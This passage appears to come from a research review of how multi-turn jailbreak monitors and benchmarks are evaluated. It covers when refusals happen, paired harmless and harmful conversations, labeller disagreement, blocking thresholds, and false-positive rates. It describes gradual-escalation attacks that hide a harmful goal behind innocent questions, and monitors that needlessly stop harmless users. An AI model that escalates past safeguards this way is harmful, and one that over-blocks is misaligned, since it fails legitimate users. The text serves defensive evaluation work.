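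Under attack, the trained model chose to answer fully in 97% of cases at turn 1 and to refuse in 76% at turn 7. It became more cautious as the attacks went on, as an assistant that follows the direction of a conversation should. But *TRACE* doesn't compare these decisions with a labelled turn by which the assistant had to stop. A refusal at turn 7 is too late if the user already had enough help to cause harm at turn 5. Attacks that succeed early also tend to drop out before turn 7, so the later turns over-represent conversations in which the model was already resisting.

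The cautious partial answer is a useful addition because a monitor that can only pass or block has only bad options when a request might be harmless, while an assistant can give general information and withhold the details. A test of timing would then have to judge how much each answer added to what the user already had, because cautious answers alone might together give the user enough to cause harm.

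### Pairs of conversations with the same opening

*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, January 2026), a benchmark of conversations about images, matches harmful and harmless conversations more closely than the TurnGate test does. The conversations in each pair have the same first two user messages and differ only in the third. Liu, Kim and colleagues wrote the pairs with the help of language models and discarded any in which a single message was openly unsafe. An assistant should answer the first two messages in both conversations, then redirect the user in the harmful one and help the user in the harmless one. If it refuses at the second message, it fails the harmless user, because nothing yet distinguishes the two conversations.

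In a second kind of pair, the harmful version states its goal in the first message and continues with innocent-sounding questions. Liu and colleagues tested 15 models on both kinds of pair, asking them after each conversation to pick the user's intention from four options. Fourteen models recognised a harmful intention more often when the conversation opened with its goal than when it escalated. The exception, InstructBLIP, did slightly worse than random guessing on both kinds. The conversations differ in more than the order of their messages, but the consistency across models is decent evidence that gradual escalation makes a harmful purpose harder to recognise, even when the model can see the whole conversation.

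Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5, for safety in the harmful conversations and for helpfulness in the harmless ones. On the escalating pairs, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 4.32 for safety and 3.45 for helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 scored 3.40 for safety and 3.82 for helpfulness. Opus recognised the harmful intention in 82.7% of the harmful conversations, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5.2, but it correctly identified only 77.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.2. A test with only the harmful half of each pair would have ranked Opus higher and left out its more frequent errors on the harmless half.

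Each score covers a whole conversation, so it doesn't show at which turn a model became cautious. The harmless endings may also be too easy to recognize, because the instructions for writing them asked for a third message that was clearly safe and unrelated to the harmful purpose. The pairs can therefore show whether suspicion from the opening carries over to a harmless request, but they are a weaker test of whether a model can tell a harmful request from a similar harmless one.

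To check the scoring, Liu and colleagues had people rate 50 samples. People gave GPT-4.1 an average safety score of 2.81 on escalating conversations, and the judge gave it 2.77. The close averages are encouraging, but the researchers don't report how often individual scores matched, and disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

### Whether labellers would agree on the turn

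A one-turn disagreement about the label can change the result a great deal, even when the monitor's decisions stay the same. In the example of 50 harmful conversations, the monitor made 70% of its stops in time. If a second labeller put the harm-enabling turn one turn earlier in every conversation, the 15 exact stops would become late and the timely rate would fall to 40%. If the second labeller put it one turn later, any stops that were one turn late would become exact, and the timely rate could rise as high as 100%.

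A conversation that Lin and colleagues use to illustrate RECAST shows how easily this can happen. RECAST gave a warning at turn 5. The main text describes the assistant's reply at turn 6 as an actionable procedure and an explicit safety violation, but the appendix puts the labelled failure at turn 7. The lead time is therefore one turn according to the main text and two according to the appendix.

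People who checked 1,000 replies in that dataset agreed with the original labels a little over 86% of the time. To find the turn where the assistant failed, a labeller has to be right about every reply up to that point. If errors were independent, a labeller who was right about 86% of replies would get all six right in a six-turn conversation only about 40% of the time. Real errors probably cluster around borderline replies, so most labels may be off by only one turn, but these tests try to measure differences that small.

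Language models both produced and checked the original labels in TurnGate's dataset, and Shen and colleagues report no measure of agreement between people. A useful check would be to have several human experts label the same conversations independently and to publish how far apart their chosen turns were. Testers could then also score each monitor against the earliest and latest plausible turns.

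### Deciding without knowing the goal

The model that labelled TurnGate's harmful conversations had access to the goal behind them, which a monitor in use does not. A student and someone planning an attack may write identical text, and no monitor can be right about both.

Suppose a share p of the users who reach a given point in identical conversations have a harmful goal. Let a miss cost c_miss and a needless stop cost c_fp. Letting the reply through costs p × c_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c_fp. Blocking is the better choice when

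p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_miss).

If missing a harmful user is nine times as bad as stopping a harmless one, the monitor should block when more than 10% of users with similar conversations mean harm. The right decision therefore depends on how common harmful users are. Half of the conversations in each of the TurnGate and RECAST datasets are harmful, but the share in ordinary use is presumably far smaller. A monitor trained on such a dataset may block in cases where nearly all real users are harmless.

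TurnGate's dataset also keeps only attacks that succeeded, even though the definition of the harm-enabling turn allows for users who mean harm but never get enough help to act on it. The dataset therefore offers no guidance on how to handle someone who keeps asking suspicious questions without getting that help.

### Needless stops in ordinary use

Sheta and colleagues show that testing a detector on artificial harmless conversations can greatly understate how often it flags real conversations. They chose a threshold for GradSafe using 537 human-written attacks and 183 harmless conversations that a language model had written about topics such as cooking and travel. At that threshold, GradSafe flagged 8.74% of the artificial conversations and 90.85% of the 2,000 real conversations from WildChat.

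Artificial writing doesn't explain all of that difference. Most of the artificial conversations had only two turns, while the researchers had chosen real ones that matched the attacks in length. Some of the real conversations also contained jailbreak attempts, so not every flag was a mistake. Still, these explanations can hardly account for a tenfold increase. A service that relied on the first figure would have blocked nearly everyone.

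TurnGate and RECAST might instead overestimate how often their monitors would stop benign conversations in ordinary use. Their benign test conversations deliberately resemble attacks, while most people's conversations do not, so the real share could be much smaller. But real users also write in ways that no generated conversation imitates, and neither paper reports a test on real conversations.

The difference would determine whether a monitor is usable. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful and that the monitor in the earlier example stops 70 of them in time. If it also needlessly stops 12% of the harmless conversations, it interrupts 1,188 of them, compared with about 50 if the rate in ordinary use is 0.5%.
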